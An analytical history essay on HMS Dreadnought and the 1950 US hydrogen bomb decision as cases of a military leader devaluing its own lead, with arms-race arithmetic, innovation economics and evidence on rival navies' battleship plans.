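# Technological leaders who undercut their own lead: HMS Dreadnought and the hydrogen bomb

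## The two decisions in brief

HMS Dreadnought was a battleship that entered service with Britain's Royal Navy in December 1906. She was faster and carried more heavy guns than any earlier battleship, and navies soon treated older battleships as second-rate. The hydrogen bomb is a nuclear weapon far more powerful than the atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan in 1945. President Harry Truman announced in January 1950 that the country would continue developing it. Britain had more first-class battleships than any other country in 1905, and the United States had nearly all the world's atomic bombs in 1950, so each was lowering the value of a weapon it had more of than anyone else. Supporters of both decisions argued that a rival would otherwise build the new weapon first. People now make a similar argument about the leading artificial intelligence companies, and these two cases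 offer a way to test it because historians can check what the rivals were actually doing.

### Britain, 1904–1906

A battleship's job was to fight other battleships. They steamed in a line, one behind the other, so that each could fire its guns to the side, and the fleet that won controlled the sea. Cruisers, which were lighter, protected merchant shipping. Ernest Pretyman, who spoke for the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, told the House of Commons that Britain needed cruisers in proportion to its trade and battleships in proportion to how many other countries had. Ships brought in 93,000 tons of food and raw materials every day, according to Hansard (the official record of parliamentary debates) for 29 February 1904.

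Britain followed a two-power standard for battleships, which required its fleet to be at least equal to the next two navies combined. Al Carns, a British defence minister in the 2020s, traced the standard to the Naval Defence Act of 1889 in a parliamentary answer reported by UK Defence Journal. In 1904 Pretyman, a minister, took it to mean a reasonable chance of winning a war against any two naval powers, not just equal numbers. Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, wanted an additional margin because more than two powers might combine against Britain, according to *The Spectator* of 5 March 1904.

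The size of Britain's lead depended on which ships were counted. Navies sorted battleships into first, second and third class, roughly by age and fighting power. Pretyman counted the first and second classes, including ships under construction, and got 63 for Britain, 64 for France and Russia together, and 61 for France and Germany together. A count in Hansard for 16 May 1904 that included the third class was worse for Britain, at 65 against 74 for France and Germany. But the French and German total included many weak ships. Hansard for 7 March 1904 records that 12 of Germany's 30 battleships were third-class and four were second-class. Only six of Britain's 65 were below the first class.

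Britain had a large lead in completed first-class ships. In *Relative Strength In Materiel Principal Navies*, part of a Scientific American reference book of the period, Hopkins and Bond counted 49 British ships at the start of 1904, against 34 for France and Germany together. The table compares their count with three that ministers confirmed or supplied in Parliament: one in another answer of 7 March 1904, one in Hansard for 28 March 1905, and a retrospective one in Hansard for 23 January 1913.

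| Battleships counted | Britain | France | Germany | Russia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-class, 1 January 1904 | 49 | 20 | 14 | 12 | Hopkins and Bond |
| Laid down from 1889 to February 1904 | 50 | 22 | 27 | 26 | Hansard, March 1904 |
| Laid down 1900–1904 | 13 | 6 | 10 | 6 | Hansard, March 1905 |
| In service with full crews, 1 April 1905 | 32 | – | 16 | – | Hansard, January 1913 |

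Britain's margin over Germany was thinner among the newer ships. It led by nearly two to one in ships laid down since 1889, but by only 13 to 10 in those from 1900 to 1904. Britain's fleet was also more spread out. Of its 32 battleships with full crews in April 1905, eight were in the Mediterranean, seven at Gibraltar and five in China, whereas all 16 German ones were in home waters. Some of the British ships were also generously classed as "first-class". Carlyon Bellairs, a former naval officer in Parliament, complained that an official return put five ships in that class although the Admiralty itself had described them, in November 1905, as three-quarters worn out and poorly protected. The reply, in Hansard for 2 July 1906, was that the return classified ships as it always had. However, Britain had also measured itself against the Russian navy, which lost most of its modern battleships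 in the war with Japan in 1904–05, before work on Dreadnought began.

Admiral Sir John Fisher (1841–1920) became First Sea Lord, the professional head of the navy, in October 1904. He had commanded the Mediterranean Fleet and carefully cultivated a reputation as a reformer. The government wanted a reformer to save money. Britain had just paid for a war in South Africa and was in a costly shipbuilding race with France and Russia, and Fisher promised to cut naval spending, as Matthew Seligmann recounts in *1914-1918-online*, an encyclopedia of the First World War. Fisher scrapped obsolete ships, regrouped the others into five fleets and squadrons, and kept only a core crew aboard ships in reserve. Spending fell at first. He also wanted a new kind of battleship, partly because other navies had plans for one.

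Fisher had a design about five months after his appointment. He persuaded the Board of Admiralty, the navy's governing body, that the next battleship should carry 12-inch guns and reach at least 21 knots. In January 1905 he set up a Committee on Designs, chose its members and chaired it himself. It reported in March. The committee still had to work out the gun layout, the engines and the protection against torpedoes, but it could not choose a different sort of ship because the Board had already settled that.

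According to John Abbatiello in *1914-1918-online*, a typical battleship of the time had four 12-inch guns (measured by the width of the bore) and an assortment of smaller ones, and steamed at 15 to 18 knots. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns in five turrets and no medium guns, only light ones to drive off torpedo boats. It could fire eight heavy guns to one side, compared with four on an older ship. Having heavy guns of a single size also made aiming easier at long range, because gunners corrected their aim by watching where the shells splashed, and the splashes were hard to tell apart when guns of several sizes fired together.

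Dreadnought was also the first battleship with turbine engines, in which steam spins sets of blades around a shaft. Earlier battleships had piston engines, which needed long overhauls and risked breaking down if they ran at full power for long. The turbines were lighter and let her sustain about 21 knots (39 km/h).

The royal dockyard at Portsmouth laid Dreadnought's keel on 2 October 1905. King Edward VII launched her on 10 February 1906, and she went into commission on 2 December 1906, though some accounts give 11 December. Fourteen months was remarkably quick for a battleship. Fisher had asked for a year, and the yard had been stockpiling material and preparing parts since May 1905. At the peak, some 3,000 men worked on her, 69 hours a week. Screens around the slipway hid the design. Because so much of the design was untried, the Admiralty held back orders for further ships until Dreadnought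 had completed her trials.

Dreadnought cost only a little more than the ships before her. Published figures range from £1,672,483 to £1,785,683. The two battleships of the preceding class, Lord Nelson and Agamemnon, which British yards were building at the same time, cost about £1.65 million each, so the increase was roughly one to eight per cent. For that the navy got ten 12-inch guns instead of four, although the older pair also carried ten 9.2-inch guns, which were much heavier than the medium guns of most battleships. Later battleships with a uniform battery of heavy guns became known as "dreadnoughts" after her, and the earlier mixed-gun ships became known as "pre-dreadnoughts".

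### The United States, 1949–1950

The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were fission bombs, which get their energy from splitting the heavy nuclei of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb, which scientists at the time called the "Super", gets much of its energy from fusing the light nuclei of hydrogen into heavier ones. Fission bombs have a practical limit to their power, but hydrogen bombs have no fixed limit.

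*U.S. Scientists Work On a Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), an article in a Salem, Oregon, newspaper, repeated a figure then in circulation, describing the hydrogen bomb as "theoretically 1,000 times more powerful" than the atomic bomb. Vaynman and Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, gave roughly the same ratio.

For four years only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its stockpile was small for most of that time. According to the official count in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, it had two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948, 170 in 1949 and 299 in 1950. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which reprints estimates from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the Soviet Union one bomb in 1949 and five in 1950. It puts the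 American total for 1949 at 235, and Vaynman and Williams round it to 200. The official figure of 170 is probably the most reliable, since it comes from the government's own records.

Those 170 bombs had a combined force of 4.19 megatons (million tons of TNT), or about 25,000 tons each. One bomb a thousand times as powerful as that average would have had about six times the force of the entire stockpile.

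The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its first fission bomb in Kazakhstan. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), a report from the US Air Force Academy, remarks that this was only four years after the first American explosion. The test surprised Western governments, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime American project, had spied for the Soviets, and their bomb closely resembled the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. An American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the test in early September, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

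Several bodies in Washington then had a say in whether to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency under David Lilienthal, developed and produced all American nuclear weapons. Its five commissioners took scientific advice from the General Advisory Committee (GAC), whose chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, spoke for the military. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, chaired by Senator Brien McMahon, handled nuclear matters in Congress. The GAC and three of the five commissioners advised against it, while the Joint Chiefs and McMahon supported it.

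In November 1949 Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Its members were Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Most of the debate was secret, but by January the subject was in the newspapers. The New York Times ran a long article about the weapon on 18 January. On 29 January Tom Connally, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said publicly that the country should build it, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

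The special committee reported on 31 January 1950, and Truman made his decision the same day and announced it in a few sentences. He had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb", until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). Truman said that the decision had been his alone. The Joint Committee called for "utmost speed".

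Truman's order was more limited than the headlines suggested. In a letter to Lilienthal of the same date, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Page 4 from Truman* (2023), he told the Commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible. The Commission and the Department of Defense would jointly decide the scale and pace of the work. Nobody yet had a workable design for the bomb, whereas Britain had a finished design for Dreadnought before it laid her down.

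The two countries' positions relative to their rivals also differed. Britain went ahead with Dreadnought before any other navy had the new kind of battleship in service, and while it still had the largest fleet of the old kind. The United States committed to the hydrogen bomb before anyone else had one, but only five months after the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly on the fission bomb.

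## How a leader can reduce its own lead, and the argument for doing so

A country that leads in a weapon usually does so because it has built more of them than anyone else. That stock loses value once someone introduces a new type that outclasses the old one or makes large numbers of it unnecessary. A leader undercuts its own lead when it introduces the new type itself, as Britain did with Dreadnought and the United States set out to do with the hydrogen bomb.

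In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) compared the two decisions and thought both governments had chosen rightly. A leader tends to be conservative, he wrote, because any big innovation undermines its lead in existing weapons. A weaker rival has an incentive to innovate, and Huntington took this as a reason for the leader to do so first if it could.

### What counts as undercutting

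If a rival introduces the newest type, the leader's stock loses just as much value, but the leader has been overtaken and starts out behind. A leaked secret can also shrink a lead, but it doesn't make the leader's weapons less effective. Klaus Fuchs's spying helped the Soviet Union get a fission bomb sooner, yet each American bomb could still destroy as much as before. Most improvements also leave the old units useful. A navy that adds a slightly faster battleship with better guns can still put its older ships in line with the new one. Whether a new type makes the old units obsolete is a matter of degree. A reasonable test is whether the leader's larger number of old units would still decide a war against a rival that had the newest type.

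A new type of weapon can lower the value of an existing stock through obsolescence or saturation. In obsolescence, the older units lose their fighting value. Dreadnought could outgun and outrun the pre-dreadnoughts, so having many of the older ships helped less than it used to.

In saturation, the old units work as well as before, but a country needs only a few of the new ones to achieve its goal. Suppose it takes 100 fission bombs to destroy a country, and the leader has 200 while the rival has 20. Only the leader can destroy the other side. If five hydrogen bombs are enough to destroy a country, then once each side has five, both can destroy the other, and it hardly matters if the leader has 50.

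After obsolescence, a leader can rebuild its lead by building more of the newest type than its rival. It can't do this after saturation, because extra units of the newest type also add little. The leader then benefits from its head start, the time between its first unit of the newest type and the rival's, but only until the rival has built enough units.

Real cases are less clear-cut. Pre-dreadnoughts could still fight one another. More bombs still help if the enemy might destroy many on the ground or shoot them down on the way. A rival that kept making fission bombs would eventually reach 100, so the hydrogen bomb may only give the leader the same problem sooner.

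### The four premises

The case for going first rests on four premises:

1. A rival will soon build the newest type whatever the leader does (the inevitability premise).
2. A leader who lets a rival go first cannot recover in time (the cost-of-being-second premise).
3. The leader's going first does not make rivals start sooner or work harder (the no-provocation premise).
4. The leader gains more from going first than it loses on its accumulated stock (the write-off premise).

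The inevitability premise would be doubtful if the rival had no design, no money for the project and no yard or laboratory able to do the work, or if it had considered the idea and rejected it. A rival that builds the newest type after the leader does may be responding to the leader, so its later ships or bombs are weak evidence that it would have built them anyway. Huntington wrote that the rival's subsequent actions had demonstrated the wisdom of each decision, but those actions would have looked much the same if the leader had provoked them. For Dreadnought, he also cited foreign plans that predated the ship, which are better evidence.

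The premise that being second would harm the leader would be weaker if the leader could have seen the rival's first unit coming and then outbuilt the rival, or if the rival's first few units were too few to win a war. Huntington made a similar argument. He thought that when a weapon takes several years to go from design to large-scale use, word gets out, and the other side can start its own programme before the first can exploit its lead. That should reassure a leader who is thinking of waiting, but it also means that a leader who goes first gains less by doing so.

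Even if a rival would have built the weapon anyway, the leader may provoke it into building sooner, for example in four years instead of eight. The leader's success shows that the weapon works, may reveal something about its design, and frightens people. It also makes the race look winnable again. Huntington compared a race with frequent innovations to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line, in which "hope springs anew with each phase". Evidence of provocation would include a rival bringing forward its budgets and schedules after the leader's decision, and its officials citing that decision as the reason in internal papers.

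The write-off premise depends heavily on whether the rival would have built the newest type anyway. If the rival would have done so in three years, the leader loses only three years' use of its existing stock by going first. If the rival would never have built it, the leader has inflicted the entire loss on itself. Huntington cites a British naval expert's estimate that Britain had to write off 75 warships and Germany only 28. Those counts alone can't show whether Britain lost by going first, because that depends on the margin it would have had if it had waited. Americans had a similar worry in 1949. Galison and Bernstein (1989) include among the questions in the hydrogen bomb debate whether the new weapon would dangerously intrude on the existing atomic arsenal.

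### A worked example

In an invented example that combines these premises, the leader has 40 old ships and builds four a year, while the rival has 20 and builds three. When the newest type appears, each old ship falls to a quarter of a new ship's value, so the leader's 40 are worth 10 new ones and the rival's 20 are worth five. Whichever side starts building the new type late loses a year of building.

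The table gives each side's strength after four years and the leader's advantage after four and ten years. The first row is a count of old ships, and the other rows use one new ship as the unit.

| What happens | Leader, year 4 | Rival, year 4 | Advantage, year 4 | Advantage, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new type appears | 40 + 16 = 56 | 20 + 12 = 32 | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Leader starts a year ahead | 10 + 16 = 26 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 1.86 | 1.56 |
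| Both start together | 10 + 16 = 26 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 1.53 | 1.43 |
| Rival starts a year ahead | 10 + 12 = 22 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Rival starts a year ahead, leader then builds eight a year | 10 + 24 = 34 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 2.00 | 2.34 |
| Leader starts a year ahead, rival then builds four a year | 10 + 16 = 26 | 5 + 12 = 17 | 1.53 | 1.22 |

If the rival is about to build the new ship anyway, the leader does much better by going first. After four years its advantage is 1.86 to 1, compared with 1.29 if the rival starts a year ahead. For a while the leader even does better than if nobody had built the new ship. After one year its advantage is 2.8 (14 against 5), because the rival has only its devalued old ships. But during the seventh year the advantage drops below what it would have been without the new ship, and by year ten it is 1.56 (50 against 32) rather than 1.60 (80 against 50).

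The advantage fades because the ratio between the fleets moves from the ratio of the stocks, 2 to 1, towards the ratio of the building rates, 4 to 3. That would happen without a new type, only more slowly. Cutting the value of both stocks to a quarter leaves the ratio between them at 2 to 1, but new construction soon outweighs them. The leader's original 40 ships represent ten years of its building, but once they are worth only 10 new ships, they represent two and a half. So a leader should care at least as much about how fast it can build as about how much it has. Britain's lead over Germany was already narrower among recent battleships than across the whole fleet.

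Huntington went further and argued that rapid innovation pushes rivals towards equality. The arithmetic supports this only if the rivals build at equal rates, because a leader with more shipyards and money keeps some lead however often new weapons make the old ones obsolete.

In the fifth row, the leader lets the rival go first and then doubles its own building. After four years it has an advantage of 2 to 1, which is better than if it had gone first at the normal rate. Huntington describes roughly this as the British navy's traditional policy, which was never to introduce anything that made existing ships obsolete, but to be ready with an emergency programme if someone else did. The comparison makes waiting look better than it is, because this leader has paid for 24 new ships instead of 16. A leader who went first and also doubled its building would be ahead by 42 to 14, or 3 to 1. Still,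 the row shows that a leader can survive being second if it has enough spare capacity and enough time to use it. The most dangerous time is after the first year, when its advantage is down to 1.25 to 1 and a rival that wanted a war would start one.

In the last row, the leader's new ship does provoke the rival, which builds four ships a year instead of three. The leader's advantage after ten years is then only 1.22, compared with 1.31 if it had let an unprovoked rival go first. Because one extra ship a year is enough to make going first the worse choice, it matters a great deal what rivals were already planning.

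The results also depend on how much value the old ships keep. If they become worthless, a leader who goes first is ahead by 16 to 9 after four years, a ratio of 1.78, while a leader who starts a year late is level at 12 to 12. The more completely the new type replaces the old, the worse it is to go second. It matters less whether the late side spends its lost year building old-style ships or nothing. If it builds old-style ships, the leader's four-year ratio falls from 1.86 to 1.76 when it goes first and rises from 1.29 to 1.35 when it goes second. The ten-year ratio for going first falls from 1.56 to 1.53.

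None of these calculations applies to saturation, because they hold only if twice as many ships are worth twice as much. Once a side has enough hydrogen bombs, doubling the number no longer doubles their value.

### Monopolists and new products

Economists have studied the similar question of whether a company that dominates a market has more or less reason than an outsider to develop a replacement for the dominant company's product. In *The Race with No Finish Line*, Skold (2023) uses ideas from business strategy to analyse the Anglo-German naval race as a contest between a dominant state and a challenger with limited resources.

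In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) considered an invention that lowers the cost of making a product. A monopolist gains only the increase over the profit it already earns, while an inventor who licenses the process to a competitive industry has no existing profit to lose.

Suppose buyers would take 20 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for each pound on the price. An invention cuts the cost of making a unit from £10 to £9. With the old process, a monopolist does best by selling 5 units at £15, for a profit of £25. With the new one, it sells 5.5 units at £14.50 and makes £30.25, so the invention is worth £5.25 to it. In a competitive industry, the price is £10 and buyers take 10 units. The inventor can charge producers a royalty of £1 a unit and collect £10, nearly twice what the invention is worth to the monopolist. Arrow proved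 that a monopolist always has less incentive to invent than an inventor who licenses to a competitive industry, whatever the size of the cost saving.

Arrow's monopolist was secure, however, because Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, a monopolist and an outsider compete for a patent, and the bigger spender is certain to win it, as Gilbert explains in his survey of the field, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006).

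In the same invented market, suppose an outsider gets the patent and the monopolist has to compete using the old process. If each firm chooses how much to produce given what the other produces, the outsider makes £16 and the former monopolist £9. The patent is therefore worth £16 to the outsider and £21.25 to the monopolist, which would make £30.25 with it and £9 without it, so the monopolist will outbid the outsider. Most of the patent's value to the monopolist comes from keeping its monopoly rather than from using the invention. The monopolist bids more because two competing firms together earn less than a single monopolist. If the invention is so good that the old process can't compete at all, the outsider would become a monopolist too, and both sides would bid the same amount.

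Jennifer Reinganum changed the answer again in 1983 by treating discovery as uncertain. In her model, as Gilbert describes it, spending more on research raises the chance of success in any given period but never guarantees it. If the invention makes the old technology obsolete, the monopolist spends less than the outsider. Both would earn the same profit from the invention, but the monopolist keeps earning its old profit until someone succeeds, and its own research tends to end that profit sooner. The monopolist therefore has little reason to hurry when the rival is unlikely to succeed soon.

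The pre-emption result can hold again if the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. Gilbert reports that one can easily construct examples in which the monopolist then invests more than twice as much as the outsider.

How rivals respond to a lead also depends on the kind of research. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, point out that when spending guarantees success, a tiny lead can make everyone else give up. In models like Reinganum's, past research has no effect on the current chance of discovery, so nobody can pull ahead and everyone keeps trying. Dreadnought looks more like the first case, since Britain could be fairly sure of getting a ship. The hydrogen bomb, which still had no workable design, looks more like the second.

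There is some evidence on which motive is stronger in practice. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied makers of computer hard disks between 1981 and 1998, when smaller disks repeatedly replaced larger ones. According to an earlier draft, Igami (2013), only about half of the established firms ever moved to the next size, and those that did moved about two years later than new entrants. The established firms had strong reasons to pre-empt entrants and could innovate more cheaply, but Igami estimated that reluctance to take sales from their own products explained at least 57 per cent of the innovation gap between them and the entrants. The study covers only one industry, and the figure depends on a model of how firms would have behaved under other conditions, but it suggests that leaders can wait too long even when they have good reasons to move.

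A challenger can also cause the leader to delay. In the model in *Disruptive Timing*, an entrant that times its entry well can postpone the established firm's response or prevent it altogether.

### Where weapons differ from products

The pre-emption argument is weaker for weapons than for patented inventions, mainly because a navy cannot patent a battleship. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist spends heavily to win a patent because the patent keeps a competitor out of the market. A navy that builds a new type of ship first gets only a head start, since its rivals can still build the same thing. Gilbert notes that without exclusive rights, being first helps mainly to the extent that secrecy keeps others from catching up.

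Even without patents, a company that goes first may end up alone in the market. Gilbert describes two firms that would compete away all their profits if both had a new process. Once one firm has it, the other has no reason to pay for the research. States mostly have the opposite incentive. The second country to get a hydrogen bomb gains a great deal, because its enemy no longer has a weapon it lacks. A leader should therefore not expect its success to discourage its rivals.

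Companies can also sell their inventions. In Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), pre-emptive patenting disappears once firms can trade patents, because the more efficient researcher always wins the race and the firms can then agree on who uses the result. Britain could not have bought Germany's right to build dreadnoughts. The nearest equivalent is an arms agreement, which neither side can be sure the other will keep.

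Military strength also differs from a commercial product because it matters mostly in comparison with an enemy's. A better product can be worth having even if every competitor has it, since customers may buy more of it. If both sides adopt a new ship, both have paid for it and may be no safer. A country that is already well ahead also gains little from a bigger margin. Huntington thought that raising a 2 to 1 advantage to 3 to 1 was rarely worth the expense and the political tension. For both reasons, a secure military leader is even more reluctant to innovate than Arrow's monopolist.

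An insecure leader may want to go first. Waiting too long can bankrupt a company, but a country that waits too long can lose a war, so its government may reasonably build a weapon first even if it thinks the rival probably won't. That reasoning is hard to refute, but it can be misused to justify almost any new weapon unless someone asks how likely the rival is to build it and how long the leader would have to respond.

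## Whether other navies would have built the new battleship first

By 1905 naval designers in several countries had proposed a battleship with a uniform battery of heavy guns, and Japan and the United States were planning to build them. The premise that other navies would have built the new battleship anyway was therefore right about the type of ship, but weaker about how soon it would appear and which rival would have it. Neither country had such a ship in service before 1910, and neither was the country that most worried the Admiralty.

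### What other navies were planning

The Admiralty's chief ship designer, Philip Watts, and his assistant J. H. Narbeth sketched battleships with uniform heavy guns in November 1902 and August 1903, according to Matthew Wright (2024) on the naval history website Navy General Board. The Admiralty therefore did not need other navies to give it the idea. Narbeth also drew a version of the Lord Nelson class with twelve 12-inch guns, but the Admiralty turned it down, partly because it wanted to start building quickly while the Russo-Japanese War was raising tensions.

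The best-known foreign proposal came from Vittorio Cuniberti, an Italian naval architect. Italy's navy had passed over his idea, so in October 1903 he published it in the annual *Jane's Fighting Ships* as an ideal battleship for Britain. His ship would carry twelve 12-inch guns and 12 inches of armour, weigh 17,000 tons and reach 24 knots. Those figures were probably optimistic, since Dreadnought was about 1,100 tons heavier despite having two fewer guns, slightly thinner armour and three knots less speed. Angus Ross (2010), in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, thinks it inconceivable that Fisher missed the article. He is probably right, but this is an inference. Italy did not lay down a dreadnought of its own until 1909.

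American interest went further. The US Navy's leading gunnery expert, Philip Alger, proposed a battleship with eight 12-inch guns in June 1902, and Homer Poundstone, another naval officer, argued in 1903 for one with twelve 11-inch guns. Both wrote in the journal of the US Naval Institute, which anyone at the Admiralty could read. In July 1903 the Naval War College began war games, which suggested that a ship with twelve 11- or 12-inch guns would equal three or more ordinary battleships.

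Congress authorised the two ships of the South Carolina class in March 1905. Designers worked out the detailed plans between July and November, but the navy did not place the contracts until July 1906. The builders laid the keels that December, the month Dreadnought went into commission. Michigan was the first to enter service, in January 1910.

The American plans are the best evidence for the premise that the new battleship was inevitable. The American war games and authorisation came before Dreadnought's design could have influenced them. News of the British ship may have affected the later steps, but the Americans took those steps slowly, which doesn't suggest alarm.

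Japan authorised the battleship Satsuma in 1904 and laid her down in May 1905, five months before Britain laid down Dreadnought. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* gives Satsuma's planned armament as twelve 12-inch guns. She ended up with four, plus twelve 10-inch guns, because there weren't enough 12-inch barrels. Japan had to import them from Britain and was short of money during its war with Russia. It didn't finish Satsuma until March 1910.

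Even with all twelve guns, Satsuma would have given Britain little reason to hurry. Japan had been Britain's ally since 1902, and a ship that depended on British gunmakers was unlikely to surprise the Admiralty.

The evidence on Germany conflicts. Wright reports that the Imperial Naval Office, which planned German warships, had been studying battleships with uniform heavy guns since 1904, and that Fisher may have known about this work. The historian John Brooks maintains that Germany would not consider more than four 11-inch guns until it heard about Dreadnought. Both accounts could be true if officials drew designs that their superiors weren't ready to adopt. Germany had not ordered such a ship by October 1905, when Britain laid Dreadnought's keel.

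Wright also cites Dirk Nottelmann, a historian of the German navy, who thinks that Britain's Lord Nelson class provoked the first German designs. If he is right, even the early German studies were partly a response to Britain, and they are weak evidence of what Germany would have done if Britain had kept to older types.

France and Russia were further behind. France's next battleships, the Danton class, still mixed two sizes of heavy gun. Politics also slowed French building. Camille Pelletan, who became navy minister in 1902, delayed his predecessor's battleships by years, as Seligmann describes in *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906*. British naval attachés reported these delays home, along with the weakness of Russia's shipyards. Russia's Evstafi-class battleships, ordered in 1903, did not enter service until 1911, so Russia could hardly have been first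 with a dreadnought, whatever its designers proposed.

The Russo-Japanese War gave every navy a reason to want more heavy guns. At the Battle of the Yellow Sea on 10 August 1904, both sides scored hits with 12-inch guns at about 14,000 yards (13 km), more than twice the range at which British and American gunners had expected to fight. Captain William Pakenham, a British observer with the Japanese fleet, reported that 12-inch fire made such an impression that 10-inch shells passed unnoticed.

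The Admiralty had already chosen Dreadnought's design when Japan destroyed most of a Russian fleet at the Battle of Tsushima in late May 1905. The Committee on Designs had reported in March, so the battle could only confirm that choice, although some accounts say it also shaped the design.

### The engines and the pace of building

Other navies were planning battleships armed entirely with big guns, but they were not planning to power them with turbines. Charles Parsons, a British engineer, had invented the steam turbine in 1884 and demonstrated it at a naval review in 1897 with a yacht that could reach 34 knots. The Royal Navy had tried turbines in two destroyers, and some small passenger ships used them. On 18 January 1905 the Committee on Designs chose turbines for Dreadnought because they would save 1,100 tons. Another Navy General Board article points out that although other countries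 had planned all-big-gun ships, Dreadnought's combination of new technologies and speed was unique.

The American ships had piston engines and a speed of about 18 knots. They could outgun a pre-dreadnought, but they couldn't easily outrun a recent one or choose the range of the fight. If the American ships had come first, Britain's older battleships would probably have lost less value than they did when Britain introduced the guns and the turbines together.

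Britain also built much faster. According to Ross, British yards normally took about two years to build a large warship, but they built Dreadnought in 14 months. The table compares her with the two foreign ships and with Invincible, the first of the fast cruisers that the Admiralty approved alongside her.

| Ship | Keel laid | In service | Heavy guns as finished | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satsuma (Japan) | May 1905 | March 1910 | Four 12-inch, twelve 10-inch | Piston |
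| Dreadnought (Britain) | October 1905 | December 1906 | Ten 12-inch | Turbine |
| Invincible (Britain) | April 1906 | March 1909 | Eight 12-inch | Turbine |
| Michigan (United States) | December 1906 | January 1910 | Eight 12-inch | Piston |

William White, who had been the navy's chief designer before Watts, argued in April 1906 that Portsmouth could have kept to Dreadnought's schedule only by using parts ordered for other ships under earlier budgets. He thought that the Admiralty could not build another ship as fast and that it had badly understated Dreadnought's cost. White opposed Fisher, so he was not a neutral critic, but no later British dreadnought was built as quickly.

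### Fisher's reasons

Fear that a rival would build such a ship first was at most one of Fisher's reasons for building Dreadnought. The papers that Ross and Wright cite are mostly about saving money, gaining speed and building a better cruiser.

The ship Fisher cared most about was an armoured cruiser, a large, fast warship with thinner armour than a battleship. In January 1904, before he became First Sea Lord, he wrote that he was keeping his detailed ideas for one from the Controller, the admiral responsible for ships and equipment, because his colleagues "would simply all have a fit". He hoped Armstrong's, a private shipbuilder, would build it without first having a buyer.

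That May Fisher circulated a paper called "Naval Necessities" to a small group of advisers. He argued that torpedo boats and submarines could now sink a battleship, so battleships of the existing kind had no use. Yet the paper listed a 21-knot battleship among the four types of ship the navy needed, along with a 25-knot armoured cruiser, a destroyer and a submarine. To avoid the contradiction, Fisher said that a battleship with such speed and guns was really an armoured cruiser. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote in the margin that the Japanese did not seem to think the battleship was dead.

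Fisher wanted guns of a single size partly because they would be cheaper to supply. In a January 1907 summary of his policy, he treated value for money as Dreadnought's main advantage, according to Wright. Selborne wanted to cut his programme for the next two years, which allowed for up to five battleships and eight armoured cruisers. The 1905–06 budget provided for one battleship, which became Dreadnought, and four armoured cruisers. The Admiralty later dropped one cruiser, and the other three became the Invincible class.

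The Committee on Designs worked on both the battleship and the cruisers. It wanted 12-inch guns for both, mainly because of a technical comparison and partly because of Pakenham's reports. Fisher had long preferred 9.2-inch or 10-inch guns because they fired faster. He accepted 12-inch guns for the battleship but agreed only reluctantly to them for the cruisers. HistoryNet dates the Board of Admiralty's approval of Invincible to 16 March 1905.

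The cruisers' armour was badly matched to their larger guns. The usual rule was that a ship's armour should withstand guns like its own. John Jellicoe, who was in charge of naval guns, thought withstanding such guns at 6,000 yards took at least 11 inches of armour, but Invincible's main belt was six inches thick. Navies later called such ships battlecruisers.

If Fisher preferred cruisers, his hurry to build the battleship needs explaining, and Ross suggests three reasons. A battleship with turbines would convince doubters more easily than a cruiser would. The public and the politicians were going to insist on battleships for some years anyway, so Fisher might as well make them fast and well armed. And Watts had designed Dreadnought inside the Admiralty, so a naval dockyard could build her under Fisher's eye, whereas the Invincible design had come from Armstrong's. Ross adds that Fisher may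 have hoped to stun rivals into hesitating over their own programmes. This motive differs from the one in the inevitability premise because it assumes that a British ship could slow rivals down.

In a 1908 letter, Fisher recalled being outvoted when he wanted to go straight to the fast cruiser, which fits this account. But Wright warns that Fisher exaggerated and sometimes lied, and that quotations from him can support almost anything. Wright therefore prefers the official policy papers, which other officers helped to write. They suggest to him that Fisher was working towards a single fast battleship with a cruiser's speed and a battleship's armour.

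In late 1905 a new Admiralty committee considered a sketch by Watts for a ship called X4, with ten 12-inch guns, armour like Dreadnought's and a speed of 24 knots. It would have been about 25 per cent heavier than Dreadnought, so the navy could have had only three for the price of four Dreadnoughts. It also needed triple gun mountings, which Britain did not have. The committee also did not want to make Dreadnought obsolete "until we possess sufficient superiority in modern Armoured Vessels over other countries".

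Fisher's own advisers thus used the traditional argument against undercutting a lead within months of the decision to build Dreadnought. The committee judged that Britain could safely wait, and recommended more ships like Dreadnought. They saw no greater foreign threat than before. With Russia defeated, Ross writes, they saw Germany as the only likely enemy in the near future, and they thought Dreadnought a match for anything it was building. If they had believed that rivals soon build whatever is possible, they should have worried about a foreign X4 too. Fisher even had a French parliamentary report that called existing battleship speeds wholly inadequate.

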